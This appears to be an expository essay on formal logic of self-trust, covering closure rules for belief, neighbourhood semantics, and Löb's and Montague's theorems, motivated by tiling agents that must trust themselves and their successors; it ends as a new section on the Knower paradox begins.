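# Which closure rules can a reasoner's beliefs obey if it is to trust itself and its successors?

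## What does it mean for a reasoner to trust its own beliefs?

A reasoner trusts its own beliefs when it accepts that whatever it believes is true. Logicians study this by modeling the reasoner as a formal theory and its beliefs as the theory's theorems. They then ask what the theory can prove about its own theorems without becoming inconsistent. The answer depends on the reasoner's closure rules, which determine what else it believes, given what it already believes. The subject grew out of Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 and a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb's theorem implies that a reasoner with the usual closure rules can accept "if I believe this statement, it is true" only for statements it already believes. Some logics drop one or more of these rules, which might leave room for more self-trust.

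A reasoner needs to trust itself as soon as it has to decide whether to act on conclusions it has not reached yet. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection*, a wiki entry on a web forum about rationality and AI, points out that a chess player deciding whether to think for another minute would stop at once if it expected its further thoughts to aim at losing. The player cannot foresee those thoughts without already having them, so it needs a general belief that whatever move it comes to think best will be a good one. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue were in a similar position when they let it play Kasparov. They could not predict its moves, but, as GreaterWrong's *Vingean reflection* recounts, they knew how it searched through possible continuations and concluded from this that it would play to win.

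*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) extended the problem to machines that build other machines. Its agents approve building agents very similar to themselves, including in their goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. A reasoner's successor is a later version of itself or a new agent that it builds to act for it. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* says that, when all the agents share the same axioms, the original agent trusts its successors if it can formally prove that their conclusions will be true. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents the reliability of such reasoning as one part of keeping self-improving AI aligned with human interests. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) still identifies Löb's theorem as the source of serious obstacles for agents that must prove that their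 actions meet some criterion.

A successor with the same axioms draws the same conclusions as the reasoner, so for the reasoner, trusting that successor amounts to trusting its own beliefs. Self-trust also affects whether a reasoner would choose to change itself. An agent is reflectively stable if it already thinks the way it wants to think and has no reason to replace its way of forming beliefs and choosing actions.

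### Belief as an operator

Bφ means "the reasoner believes φ", where φ is any sentence. The symbols ¬, ∧, → and ↔ stand for "not", "and", "if … then" and "exactly when". The sentence Bφ → φ expresses trust in a single belief, and logicians call it reflection for φ. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic*, the corresponding formula for knowledge means that whatever an agent knows is true, which is part of the ordinary meaning of "know". Beliefs can be false, so the formula for belief is a claim about the reasoner's reliability, and it is an open question whether the reasoner is in a position to make that claim.

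To make such claims, the reasoner needs a language in which sentences can be about sentences. Arithmetic is enough, because every sentence can be given a code number, its Gödel number, which turns statements about sentences into statements about numbers. A provability predicate of a theory T is an arithmetical formula that is provable of exactly the theorems of T. In *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem* (Kurahashi, 2025), T contains Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the natural numbers), and T proves φ if and only if a base theory, usually Peano arithmetic or T itself, proves that the predicate holds of φ's code number. The obvious example is the formula "some number codes a proof in T of the sentence with code x". If B is a provability predicate, we get the standard model of a reasoner, which believes what it can prove and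 can prove things about what it believes.

The definition does not determine which closure laws T can prove about B. If T proves φ and ψ, it also proves φ ∧ ψ, and so it proves Bφ, Bψ and B(φ ∧ ψ). It does not follow that T proves the general law Bφ ∧ Bψ → B(φ ∧ ψ), which also covers sentences that T does not prove. For those sentences, the proof has to rely on how the formula B is constructed. Two provability predicates can therefore apply to exactly the same theorems and still obey different laws. Without this difference there would be no choice of closure rules to discuss, because the theorems of an ordinary theory are in fact closed under all the usual ones.

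### The closure rules

Six principles matter here. Some are rules, which start from something the reasoner's logic proves. The others are axioms, which are sentences the logic proves for every φ and ψ.

| Principle | Statement | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Necessitation (N) | If φ is provable, so is Bφ. | It is a matter of logic that the shop is open or not open, and Maria believes that it is open or not open. |
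| Congruence (E) | If φ ↔ ψ is provable, so is Bφ ↔ Bψ. | Maria believes that Ann is taller than Bob exactly when she believes that Bob is shorter than Ann. |
| Monotonicity (M) | If φ → ψ is provable, so is Bφ → Bψ. | Maria believes that there is a red scarf in the suitcase, so she believes that there is a scarf in it. |
| Aggregation (C) | Bφ ∧ Bψ → B(φ ∧ ψ) | Maria believes that the stove is off and believes that the cat is indoors, so she believes "the stove is off and the cat is indoors". |
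| Distribution (K) | B(φ → ψ) → (Bφ → Bψ) | Maria believes that rain means no match, and believes that it is raining, so she believes that there is no match. |
| Positive introspection (4) | Bφ → BBφ | Maria believes that her keys are in the drawer, and she believes that she believes it. |

Work on provability predicates uses the names D1, D2 and D3 for necessitation, distribution and positive introspection. Every provability predicate there satisfies necessitation, since it is half of the definition.

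Monotonicity is easy to confuse with distribution. Monotonicity applies only when the logic proves that φ implies ψ, for example that a red scarf is a scarf. Distribution requires only that Maria believe the implication, and she could be wrong. For example, she might believe that the local club never plays in the rain.

Monotonicity implies congruence, because a provable equivalence is a pair of provable implications. Many textbooks state monotonicity as an axiom, B(φ ∧ ψ) → Bφ ∧ Bψ, which is equivalent to the rule form given congruence. If φ provably implies ψ, then φ is provably equivalent to φ ∧ ψ, so a reasoner that believes φ also believes φ ∧ ψ by congruence, and therefore believes ψ by the axiom.

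Monotonicity and aggregation together give distribution. Pacuit (2007), in *Neighborhood Semantics for Modal Logic*, a set of course notes, has the short derivation:

1. ((φ → ψ) ∧ φ) → ψ is a tautology.
2. Monotonicity turns this into B((φ → ψ) ∧ φ) → Bψ.
3. Aggregation gives B(φ → ψ) ∧ Bφ → B((φ → ψ) ∧ φ).
4. Chaining line 3 to line 2 gives B(φ → ψ) ∧ Bφ → Bψ, which is distribution.

Given necessitation, distribution also implies monotonicity and aggregation. If φ → ψ is provable, necessitation makes B(φ → ψ) provable, and distribution then yields Bφ → Bψ, which is monotonicity. Aggregation follows from the tautology φ → (ψ → (φ ∧ ψ)) by applying necessitation once and distribution twice. So for any reasoner that obeys necessitation, and hence for every provability predicate, distribution is equivalent to monotonicity plus aggregation. Giving up distribution means giving up at least one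 of the two, and which one matters a good deal.

A logic with an operator such as B is a modal logic. It is normal if it has both necessitation and distribution, and non-normal otherwise. Starting from congruence, one can accept or refuse each of M, C and N, which makes eight logics, and only the one with all three is normal.

Pacuit collects several reasons for dropping these rules that don't involve self-reference. Let Bφ mean "Ann has a strategy that guarantees φ". In a small game, Ann moves left or right and then Bob moves. If she goes left, p is true whatever Bob does, and if she goes right, q is. She can guarantee either one, but no move guarantees both, so aggregation fails. J. Forrester's paradox of gentle murder is a counterexample to monotonicity in the logic of obligation. Jones ought not to murder Smith, but if he does, he ought to do it gently. Suppose he does murder Smith. Then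 he ought to murder Smith gently. Murdering gently implies murdering, so by monotonicity for "ought", Jones ought to murder Smith.

### Neighbourhood semantics

To show that one principle can hold without another, we need a model in which the first holds and the second fails. The familiar models for modal logic, due to Saul Kripke, consist of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. At each world, the reasoner considers a certain set of worlds possible and believes whatever is true in all of them. Beliefs defined this way always obey necessitation, monotonicity and aggregation, so Kripke's models can't show whether any of the three can hold without the others.

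Dana Scott and Richard Montague independently proposed something looser. The truth set of a sentence is the set of worlds at which it is true. Give each world w a list L(w) of sets of worlds, in any way you like, and let Bφ be true at w exactly when the truth set of φ is on L(w). The list simply records what the reasoner believes at w. Logicians call the sets on it neighbourhoods of w, hence the name neighbourhood semantics. Congruence holds automatically, since equivalent sentences have the same truth set and the list cannot tell them apart. Every other principle is a condition on the lists:

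- Necessitation: the set of all worlds is on every list.
- Monotonicity: a list that contains a set also contains every larger set around it.
- Aggregation: a list that contains two sets also contains their overlap.
- Positive introspection: if X is on L(w), then so is the set of all worlds whose lists contain X.
- Weak consistency (P), the statement ¬B(0 = 1): the empty set is on no list.
- Pairwise consistency (D), the statements ¬(Bφ ∧ B¬φ), one for each φ: no list contains both a set and its complement.
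- Reflection for every φ: each set on L(w) has w itself as a member.

Pacuit proves most of these correspondences. Kogure (2025), in *Provability interpretation of non-normal modal logics having neighborhood semantics*, includes the set of all worlds on every list from the start, because the models must match provability predicates, which always obey necessitation.

For example, a model can have three worlds, a, b and c, that share the same list, containing exactly the sets with at least two members: {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, c} and {a, b, c}. The set of all worlds is on the list, so necessitation holds. Adding worlds to a set on the list leaves it with at least two members, so monotonicity holds. The complement of a set on the list has at most one member, so pairwise consistency holds, and so does weak consistency. But aggregation fails. If p is true only at a and b, and q only at a and c, the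 reasoner believes both p and q. It does not believe p ∧ q, which is true only at a, because {a} is not on the list.

The derivation above implies that distribution fails too, and a direct check confirms it. The sentence p → (p ∧ q) is true at a and c, so the reasoner believes it. It also believes p, but it does not believe p ∧ q. Positive introspection still holds. Every world has the same list, so if the reasoner believes a sentence at one world, it believes it at every world. The set of all worlds is on the list, so the reasoner also believes that it believes the sentence.

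Pacuit's lecture slides contain a natural reading of this model, in which each world is a voter and the group accepts whatever a majority accepts. Majority acceptance satisfies congruence, monotonicity and pairwise consistency, but it fails aggregation because a majority can favour each of two motions while only one member favours both. Belief defined as sufficiently high probability fails aggregation in much the same way. The three-world reasoner is still in an odd state, because it believes "this is not world a", "this is not world b" and "this is not world c". Any two of these beliefs are compatible, but all three cannot be true together, and at every world exactly one of them is false.

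Distribution does not imply monotonicity without necessitation. Suppose there are two worlds, a and b, and the list of believed sets at each contains only {a}. Distribution holds vacuously, because any conditional with {a} as its antecedent is true at b, so its truth set is never {a} and it is never believed. Monotonicity fails because {a} is believed but its superset {a, b} is not. Pacuit's notes state the equivalence over congruence alone, which this model refutes.

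### Grades of self-trust

Self-trust comes in degrees, and a natural measure of it is the set of sentences φ for which the reasoner can prove Bφ → φ.

The lowest grade covers only the sentence 0 = 1. The reasoner can prove that 0 = 1 is false, so "if I believe 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" reduces to "I do not believe 0 = 1". This is weak consistency, the subject of most textbook versions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

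Next, let φ be any sentence that the reasoner can refute. Again Bφ → φ reduces to ¬Bφ, so the reasoner has this grade of trust if it obeys the Rosser rule: whenever ¬φ is provable, so is ¬Bφ. The rule is named after J. Barkley Rosser, whose modified provability predicates count a proof only if no proof of the negation comes before it. With congruence, the rule follows from weak consistency, because every refutable sentence is provably equivalent to 0 = 1. Without congruence, a reasoner might be able to prove that it does not believe 0 = 1 but be unable to prove the same for 0 = 2. No neighbourhood model can represent this case, because congruence holds in all of them.

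The top grade is full reflection, Bφ → φ for every φ. If the reasoner has already proved φ, then Bφ → φ follows at once. If it has refuted φ, the Rosser rule is enough to derive Bφ → φ. Full reflection therefore adds something only for sentences that the reasoner has neither proved nor refuted. For the chess player, the conclusions of the next minute's thought are of this kind. Intermediate grades cover some chosen class of sentences, for instance arithmetical claims that a finite calculation can check.

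Pairwise consistency, ¬(Bφ ∧ B¬φ), does not fit on this scale because it is not a case of reflection. It rules out believing both φ and ¬φ, but does not require any belief to be true. Full reflection implies it, because if φ and ¬φ were both believed, both would be true, which is impossible. Kurahashi works out how the principles weaker than full reflection are related for provability predicates.

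- Pairwise consistency gives the Rosser rule. If ¬φ is provable, then B¬φ is provable by necessitation, and pairwise consistency excludes Bφ.
- The Rosser rule gives weak consistency, since 0 = 1 is refutable.
- Weak consistency gives the Rosser rule back if the reasoner obeys congruence.
- The Rosser rule gives pairwise consistency back if the reasoner obeys aggregation. Belief in φ and in ¬φ would bring belief in φ ∧ ¬φ, which is refutable.

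So a reasoner with congruence and aggregation that has one of the three has them all. This is why normal modal logic cannot express the difference between weak and pairwise consistency, a limitation that *Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics* (Kogure and Kurahashi, 2022) stresses. Without aggregation, the two can differ. If there are again two worlds and every non-empty set is on both lists, the reasoner believes anything it cannot exclude. It obeys necessitation, monotonicity and weak consistency, but it believes both p and ¬p whenever p is true at one world and false at the other.

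Kurahashi also distinguishes pairwise consistency from the single sentence "for every φ, I do not believe both φ and ¬φ". Pairwise consistency is an infinite collection of statements, one for each φ, that the reasoner does not believe both φ and ¬φ. The single sentence implies every statement in the collection. But being able to prove each statement is not enough to prove the single sentence, because the reasoner may have no one argument that covers all cases.

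### Sentences about their own believability

Neighbourhood models leave out what makes self-trust difficult. For example, a model with one world, whose list contains only the set of that world, satisfies all six closure rules and full reflection. So the rules alone do not prevent complete self-trust.

The trouble starts in arithmetic. To carry a modal principle over, logicians replace each letter by an arithmetical sentence and B by a provability predicate applied to code numbers, and the principle holds for the predicate if T proves the result for every choice of sentences. "Every choice" includes sentences about their own code numbers. The fixed-point lemma guarantees that there are such sentences: for any formula A(x) with one free variable there is a sentence D such that the theory proves

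D ↔ A(the code of D).

*Supplement to Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (Raatikainen, 2015) gives the full proof, which relies on substitution. Putting a number in place of the variable in a formula is a mechanical operation, and so is the matching operation on codes, so arithmetic can describe it. Let F(x) be the formula "A holds of the code of the sentence that results from putting the number x into the formula with code x". Let k be the code of F(x), and let D be F(k). D is then the sentence "A holds of the code of the sentence that results from putting k into the formula with code k". The formula with code k is F(x), and putting k into it results in F(k), which is D. The theory can prove each step of this calculation, so it proves that D is equivalent to "A holds of the code of D".

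For self-trust the important choice of A is "the reasoner does not believe the sentence with code x". The lemma then supplies a sentence G for which the reasoner proves

G ↔ ¬BG.

In English, G is "I do not believe this sentence". Suppose the reasoner proved G. It would then prove BG by necessitation and ¬BG by the equivalence, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent reasoner that obeys necessitation therefore never proves G. If its beliefs are what it can prove, it does not believe G either, so G is true.

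Anyone who assumes the reasoner is consistent can make that argument. The reasoner itself starts without that assumption. If it is given some trust in itself, it may be able to follow the same steps and conclude G, which no consistent reasoner can do. Self-trust can therefore destroy the reliability it was supposed to express. We call self-trust safe when adding it leaves the reasoner consistent.

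The test applies to the reasoner after the addition, so B must describe the enlarged reasoner's beliefs. Otherwise the test would be too easy to pass. A theory whose theorems are all true can safely add the axiom "the old theory is consistent", but the resulting stronger theory still does not prove its own consistency.

Consistency is a weak requirement, but a reasoner that uses classical logic must meet it. Such a reasoner can prove any sentence from a contradiction, so it would prove that every plan succeeds and also that every plan fails, and its approval of a plan would carry no information. A consistent reasoner can still be mistaken. The three-world reasoner never believes both a sentence and its negation, yet there is no world in which all its beliefs are true.

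## Why do the usual closure rules prevent self-trust?

By Löb's theorem, a reasoner with all six closure rules can trust its own belief in φ, in the sense of proving Bφ → φ, only if it also proves φ. The proof uses necessitation, monotonicity, aggregation and positive introspection, and a sentence that refers to its own believability.

### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem grew out of a question that Leon Henkin posed in 1952 (date from *Provability Logic*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Gödel had used a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. Henkin asked whether a sentence H is provable if it is equivalent to its own provability, so that the reasoner proves H ↔ BH. At first sight, H could be either true and provable or false and unprovable. Löb proved that H is always provable. The equivalence includes BH → H, which is reflection for H, and Löb found that if a reasoner can prove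 reflection for a sentence, it can prove the sentence itself.

The argument uses a sentence λ that means "if the reasoner believes λ, then φ". The fixed-point lemma gives λ when A(x) is the formula "if the reasoner believes the sentence with code x, then φ". The reasoner proves every sentence in the middle column below.

| Line | Sentence | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bφ → φ | Assumption |
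| 2 | λ ↔ (Bλ → φ) | Fixed-point lemma |
| 3 | Bλ → B(Bλ → φ) | Monotonicity, from line 2 |
| 4 | Bλ → BBλ | Positive introspection |
| 5 | Bλ → B(Bλ ∧ (Bλ → φ)) | Aggregation, from lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | B(Bλ ∧ (Bλ → φ)) → Bφ | Monotonicity, from a tautology |
| 7 | Bλ → Bφ | Lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | Bλ → φ | Lines 7 and 1 |
| 9 | λ | Lines 8 and 2 |
| 10 | Bλ | Necessitation, from line 9 |
| 11 | φ | Lines 10 and 8 |

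By line 7 the reasoner has proved, without using self-trust, that believing λ would lead it to believe φ. It uses self-trust only at line 8, to go from "I would believe φ" to "φ would be true". Line 8 is equivalent to λ, so the reasoner has proved λ. It therefore believes λ, and φ follows by line 8.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) proves the theorem in twelve lines using distribution. This version uses monotonicity and aggregation instead, to make it easier to see what each contributes. The reasoner needs aggregation once, at line 5, to combine Bλ and Bλ → φ into a single belief. It uses monotonicity at lines 3 and 6. Congruence would be enough at line 3, because λ and Bλ → φ are provably equivalent, but not at line 6, where the reasoner moves from a stronger sentence to a weaker one.

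The converse of Löb's theorem is trivial, so this reasoner can prove the reflection statement Bφ → φ for exactly those sentences φ that it can prove. If it proved reflection for every sentence, it would therefore prove every sentence. It cannot consistently prove reflection even for just the sentences it can refute. If it refutes φ and also proves Bφ → φ, then by Löb's theorem it proves φ, so it is inconsistent.

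### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

Reflection for the sentence 0 = 1 amounts to weak consistency. By Löb's theorem, if the reasoner proves its own weak consistency, it also proves 0 = 1. A consistent reasoner with the usual closure rules therefore cannot prove its own weak consistency. It also cannot prove its pairwise consistency, which implies weak consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem in its usual form; refined versions vary both the closure rules and the consistency statement.

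The theorem gives no reason to suspect that arithmetic is inconsistent. Smullyan's *Forever Undecided* (1987), a book of logic puzzles that builds up to Gödel's and Löb's theorems, compares relying on a theory's proof of its own consistency to believing a man is truthful because he says he is. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency, so such a proof would not be evidence that the theory is consistent. A different theory can prove that arithmetic is consistent.

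Suppose a reasoner knows that it will accept a plan only after proving the plan safe. To approve the plan in advance, it must infer "the plan is safe" from "I will have proved that the plan is safe". Löb's theorem rules out this inference because it is an instance of reflection for a sentence the reasoner has not yet proved.

### Smullyan's believers

The proof does not require B to mean provability. *Logicians Who Reason About Themselves* (Smullyan, 1986) applies such results to people and their beliefs. Smullyan's *Forever Undecided* develops the idea through visits to an island where knights make only true statements and knaves make only false ones.

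In one puzzle, a reasoner's doctor says that a cure will work if the reasoner believes it will. The reasoner trusts the doctor, so it accepts BC → C, where C is "the cure will work". It has no other evidence for C, and no reason to expect that it will ever believe C. Then an islander says, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, then the cure will work."

The reasoner argues as follows. Suppose I come to believe that he is a knight. Then I will believe what he said. I will also believe that I believe he is a knight, so I will believe that the cure will work, and by the doctor's rule it will. So if I believe he is a knight, the cure will work. That is what he said, so he is a knight. Now I do believe that he is a knight, so the cure will work.

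The islander's remark corresponds to λ, and the doctor's advice corresponds to line 1. The reasoner comes to believe in the cure without learning anything about medicine.

Smullyan sorts reasoners by how much they know about their own beliefs. Even the simplest, type 1, believes every tautology and draws every conclusion that follows by modus ponens. The other types also accept closure rules for B. The table gives the results for reasoners that believe some equivalence of the form p ↔ ¬Bp. A reasoner comes to believe one when an islander tells it "You will never believe that I am a knight".

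| Type | Closure rules for B | What it believes about itself | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Every belief I have is true | It believes some p and also believes that it does not believe p |
| 1* | Monotonicity | I never believe a sentence while believing that I don't | It does exactly that |
| 3 | Necessitation and distribution | The same | It is inconsistent |
| 4 | Necessitation, distribution and positive introspection | I am consistent | It is inconsistent |

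As the reasoner's rules get stronger down the table, weaker kinds of self-trust are enough to cause trouble. The type 4 reasoner has all the usual rules, and its row is Gödel's second theorem. The first row is a problem for any attempt to rescue full self-trust, because that reasoner goes wrong even with no closure rules for B.

Smullyan calls a reasoner conceited if it believes Bφ → φ for every φ, and modest if it believes Bφ → φ only when it believes φ. In these terms, Löb's theorem states that every type 4 reasoner is modest, provided that for every φ it has a sentence like λ. If someone persuades a modest reasoner that its belief in φ would be correct, it believes φ, even if φ is false. The patient in the puzzle is modest, and could have been persuaded just as easily that a useless cure works.

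A type 4 reasoner with these sentences can also prove that it is modest, which is the sentence

B(Bφ → φ) → Bφ,

known as Löb's axiom. Call this sentence L. Suppose the reasoner believes L and also believes Bφ → φ. By positive introspection it believes B(Bφ → φ). Together with L, this leads it to believe Bφ, and from Bφ and Bφ → φ it comes to believe φ. So if it believes L, then L is true. The reasoner can carry out this argument itself, which gives it a proof of BL → L, and by Löb's theorem it proves L.

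nLab's *Löb's theorem*, a page in an online mathematics reference work, puts a false sentence in place of φ. The axiom then becomes: if I believe that I am consistent, I believe a falsehood. So the reasoner can prove that believing in its own consistency would make it inconsistent, but it still can't prove that it is consistent.

Löb's axiom implies positive introspection, as Saul Kripke, Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently discovered. The derivation in *Forever Undecided* uses only monotonicity and the axiom, which it applies to the formula φ ∧ Bφ.

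1. Bχ → Bφ, by monotonicity, because χ implies φ.
2. φ → (Bχ → χ), from line 1.
3. Bφ → B(Bχ → χ), by monotonicity from line 2.
4. B(Bχ → χ) → Bχ, by Löb's axiom for χ.
5. Bχ → BBφ, by monotonicity, because χ implies Bφ.
6. Bφ → BBφ, from lines 3, 4 and 5.

A monotone reasoner that gives up positive introspection must therefore give up Löb's axiom too.

### What happens to KD45 and S5

Logicians usually model belief with the logic KD45 and knowledge with S5. Both are normal, so they have necessitation and distribution. KD45 adds pairwise consistency, positive introspection and negative introspection, ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ. Negative introspection means that if Maria does not believe that it is raining, she believes that she does not believe it. S5, where B means "knows", adds negative introspection and full reflection to the same two rules.

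Ahrenbach asks what becomes of these logics when the reasoner can also form sentences like λ. KD45 has every rule that the proof of Löb's theorem uses, so it yields Löb's axiom. Pairwise consistency then leads to a contradiction in five lines:

1. ¬B(φ ∧ ¬φ), from pairwise consistency and monotonicity.
2. B(φ ∧ ¬φ) → (φ ∧ ¬φ), from line 1, since a conditional with a false antecedent is true.
3. B(B(φ ∧ ¬φ) → (φ ∧ ¬φ)), by necessitation.
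4. B(B(φ ∧ ¬φ) → (φ ∧ ¬φ)) → B(φ ∧ ¬φ), by Löb's axiom.
5. B(φ ∧ ¬φ), from lines 3 and 4.

By line 5 the reasoner believes a contradiction, but line 1 rules this out. This is Gödel's second theorem again, because a KD45 reasoner's logic proves every axiom of KD45, and so the reasoner proves its own consistency.

S5 fails faster, although positive introspection (Bφ → BBφ) is not among its axioms. Ahrenbach derives it from reflection and negative introspection. Reflection gives B¬Bφ → ¬Bφ, and hence Bφ → ¬B¬Bφ. Negative introspection then gives Bφ → B¬B¬Bφ. It also gives ¬B¬Bφ → Bφ, so B¬B¬Bφ → BBφ by monotonicity, and therefore Bφ → BBφ. S5 thus has all the rules behind Löb's theorem, and since it also has Bφ → φ as an axiom for every φ, the reasoner knows every sentence, true or false. Jaakko Hintikka's logic of knowledge, S4, leaves out negative introspection but also fails, because it keeps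 reflection and positive introspection.

One could drop consistency from KD45, or reflection from S5, and let Löb's theorem stand. Ahrenbach rejects this because knowledge would no longer have to be true and a logic of belief would no longer be a standard for correct reasoning. Without the truth axiom, both kinds of introspection can coexist with self-reference, as Ahrenbach suggests, but only in a reasoner that believes everything. If it believes φ, then by monotonicity it believes the weaker sentence Bφ → φ. If it does not believe φ, then by negative introspection it believes ¬Bφ, and again it believes Bφ → φ. So B(Bφ → φ) holds for every φ, and by Löb's axiom, so does Bφ. The logic stays consistent because B can apply to every sentence. In *Provability predicate*, Sevilla Molina lists a formula true of everything as a trivial case that satisfies all the usual conditions. A reasoner with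 useful beliefs must therefore give up negative introspection as well.

### Do these logics have to contain such sentences?

Defenders of KD45 and S5 can reply that nobody meant these logics to contain self-referential sentences. Formulas in these logics are built from letters such as p and q by adding connectives and B, so no formula can refer to itself. The ordinary models also exclude such sentences. In the one-world model that satisfies full reflection, for example, the reasoner believes a sentence exactly when it is true, so no sentence can be true exactly when the reasoner does not believe it.

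The choice of notation can affect whether paradoxes arise. In MIRI's *Thomas Bolander on self-reference and agent introspection* (2014), the logician Thomas Bolander explains that knowledge can be represented either by a modal operator, which attaches to sentences, or by a predicate, which applies to names of sentences. Predicates are usually more expressive, which can allow paradoxical sentences. Bolander's *From Logic Programming Semantics to the Consistency of Syntactical Treatments of Knowledge* notes that predicates attracted AI researchers because they let agents express stronger beliefs about their own beliefs. But Richard Montague in 1963 and Richmond Thomason in 1980 had shown that this approach is prone to inconsistency.

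Operators are safe only if the language has no other source of self-reference. Perlis (1988) argued in *Languages with Self Reference II* that operators lose their apparent advantages over predicates when the language has such a source. Holliday and Pacuit use a modal logic to reproduce the reasoning behind the paradoxical sentence "Ann does not believe this sentence is true".

Ahrenbach has two replies to the defence. The first is that people can understand a sentence such as "If I know this sentence is true, then 1+1=2", so a logic of human knowledge should be able to handle it. The second is that logicians already add self-referential notions to S5, such as common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when it is true and everyone knows that it is common knowledge. The second reply is weak, because this definition doesn't put common knowledge inside a negation or in the antecedent of a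 conditional, and Kripke's models can accommodate such definitions. The contradictions depend on λ appearing in the antecedent of a conditional, as it does in λ ↔ (Bλ → φ).

Smullyan's patient could escape by refusing to believe that every islander is a knight or a knave, because it would then have no reason to accept the equivalence. A reasoner that can do arithmetic cannot escape this way if an arithmetical formula describes its beliefs, because the fixed-point lemma then makes the equivalence a theorem. A machine forms its beliefs by computation, and arithmetic can describe any computation, so there is a formula for "this procedure eventually accepts the sentence with code x". If the reasoner can also prove, for each φ, that Bφ is equivalent to this formula applied to φ's code, then it has a sentence λ for its operator B, and Löb's proof goes through. The escape works only for a reasoner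 that lacks arithmetic or cannot connect B with a description of how it forms beliefs.

### The assumptions behind the proof

Ahrenbach names four conditions for Löb's theorem: a sentence like λ, distribution, positive introspection and necessitation. Splitting distribution in two makes five. Rejecting any one of the five blocks this proof, but replacing classical logic with intuitionistic logic does not, because the proof never uses the law of excluded middle, which intuitionistic logic drops. Even if this proof is blocked, a different one might reach a similar conclusion from fewer assumptions.

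- **Self-referential sentences (line 2).** Without them, the reasoner cannot fully describe its own beliefs in arithmetic.
- **Necessitation (line 10).** Without it, the reasoner could prove λ and be unable to prove that it believes λ.
- **Monotonicity (lines 3 and 6).** Without it, the reasoner could believe "φ and ψ" and fail to believe φ.
- **Aggregation (line 5).** Without it, the reasoner could believe Bλ and believe Bλ → φ but never put the two together.
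- **Positive introspection (line 4).** Without it, the reasoner could believe λ and not believe that it does. Ahrenbach's own repairs give up this assumption.

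## Can any weakening of closure permit full trust?

Full reflection (Bφ → φ for every φ) conflicts with necessitation alone, so a reasoner cannot keep both by giving up monotonicity, aggregation or positive introspection. Richard Montague proved this in 1963, with an argument much shorter than Löb's.

### Montague's theorem

The argument uses the sentence G, "I do not believe this sentence". A reasoner with full reflection and necessitation proves each of these lines:

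1. G ↔ ¬BG, by the fixed-point lemma.
2. BG → G, which is reflection for G.
3. BG → ¬BG, from lines 2 and 1.
4. ¬BG, because a sentence that implies its own negation is false.
5. G, from lines 4 and 1.
6. BG, by necessitation from line 5.

Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other. Löb's proof needs monotonicity, aggregation and introspection to get from belief in λ to belief in φ. The proof here never derives one belief from another, so it does not even use congruence.

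The weakest logic considered in *Modal logical aspects of provability predicates and consistency statements* (Kogure and Kurahashi, 2025) has necessitation as its only rule for B. The paper credits Montague with showing that no normal logic with the reflection axiom describes a provability predicate. The six lines extend this result to non-normal logics, since every provability predicate obeys necessitation. Weakening the arithmetic doesn't help much. *A Paradox Remains* (Petzolt, 2008) states the theorem for Robinson arithmetic, which has addition and multiplication but no induction.

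Schuster and Horsten (2022) argue in *On the pure logic of justified belief* that the problem is not limited to idealised reasoners that believe everything they can prove, because the argument applies necessitation only once. An ordinary reasoner that has worked through lines 1 to 5, and has come to believe G as a result, already faces the problem.

The reasoner is already mistaken about itself by line 5, where it has proved both G and "I do not believe G". Smullyan's type 1 reasoner makes the same mistake without any closure rules for B. Necessitation turns the mistake into a contradiction.

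### Believing in one's own reliability

A more modest reasoner might assert only that it believes Bφ → φ. It then asserts B(Bφ → φ) for every φ, which we can call believed reflection. This differs from asserting Bφ → φ if the reasoner can describe a belief without endorsing it. Maria, studying her own mind as a psychologist would, might establish that she believes she is a good driver without establishing that she is one. But if a reasoner's beliefs are exactly its theorems, and it is right about what they are, then believed reflection makes every sentence Bφ → φ a theorem, and Montague's argument applies.

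For other reasoners, G still causes trouble:

1. G ↔ ¬BG, by the fixed-point lemma.
2. (BG → G) ↔ G. If BG → G holds, then BG would imply ¬BG, so ¬BG holds and therefore G. The other direction is trivial.
3. B(BG → G), by believed reflection.
4. BG, by congruence from lines 2 and 3.
5. ¬G, from lines 4 and 1.
6. B¬G, by necessitation from line 5.

The reasoner has proved that it believes both G and ¬G. Aggregation combines these into belief in the contradiction G ∧ ¬G, and monotonicity then gives belief in every sentence.

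Believed reflection and congruence are enough to make a reasoner believe that 0 = 1, even without aggregation to combine its two opposite beliefs. Line 5 refutes G, so G is provably equivalent to 0 = 1, and congruence turns BG into B(0 = 1). This derivation doesn't use line 6, so it doesn't need necessitation either.

Without congruence, believed reflection is possible. Suppose a reasoner proves the theorems of Peano arithmetic, and believes only those theorems and every sentence of the form Bφ → φ. (The fixed-point lemma allows the definition of B to mention B.) This reasoner obeys necessitation, proves B(Bφ → φ) for every φ, and does not believe 0 = 1. But it derives no further beliefs from its trust in itself. It believes BG → G but not G, although it can prove that the two are equivalent.

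Richmond Thomason's 1980 theorem, the classic result about belief, assumes much more than the derivation above. In Schuster and Horsten's statement, it shows that distribution, positive introspection, belief in every logical axiom, believed reflection and weak consistency are jointly inconsistent. Schuster and Horsten show that introspection is unnecessary if the reasoner has full necessitation. In the derivation above, congruence, believed reflection and weak consistency are enough for a contradiction. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) calls mere belief in one's own soundness "already deadly".

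Schuster and Horsten's theorem rules out believed reflection as a general law, though the principle can look harmless even for a fallible reasoner. They consider the defence that a historian who expects to find some mistake in her book may still stand behind each sentence in it, because her beliefs are a good guide to the truth. This defence cannot cover every sentence, since at least one, G, has to be an exception.

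### The Knower paradox and the closure debate

Philosophers discuss these arguments mainly as the Knower paradox, in which B means "knows". Nobody can know a falsehood, so few philosophers are willing to give up reflection, and many have looked for the fault in closure instead.

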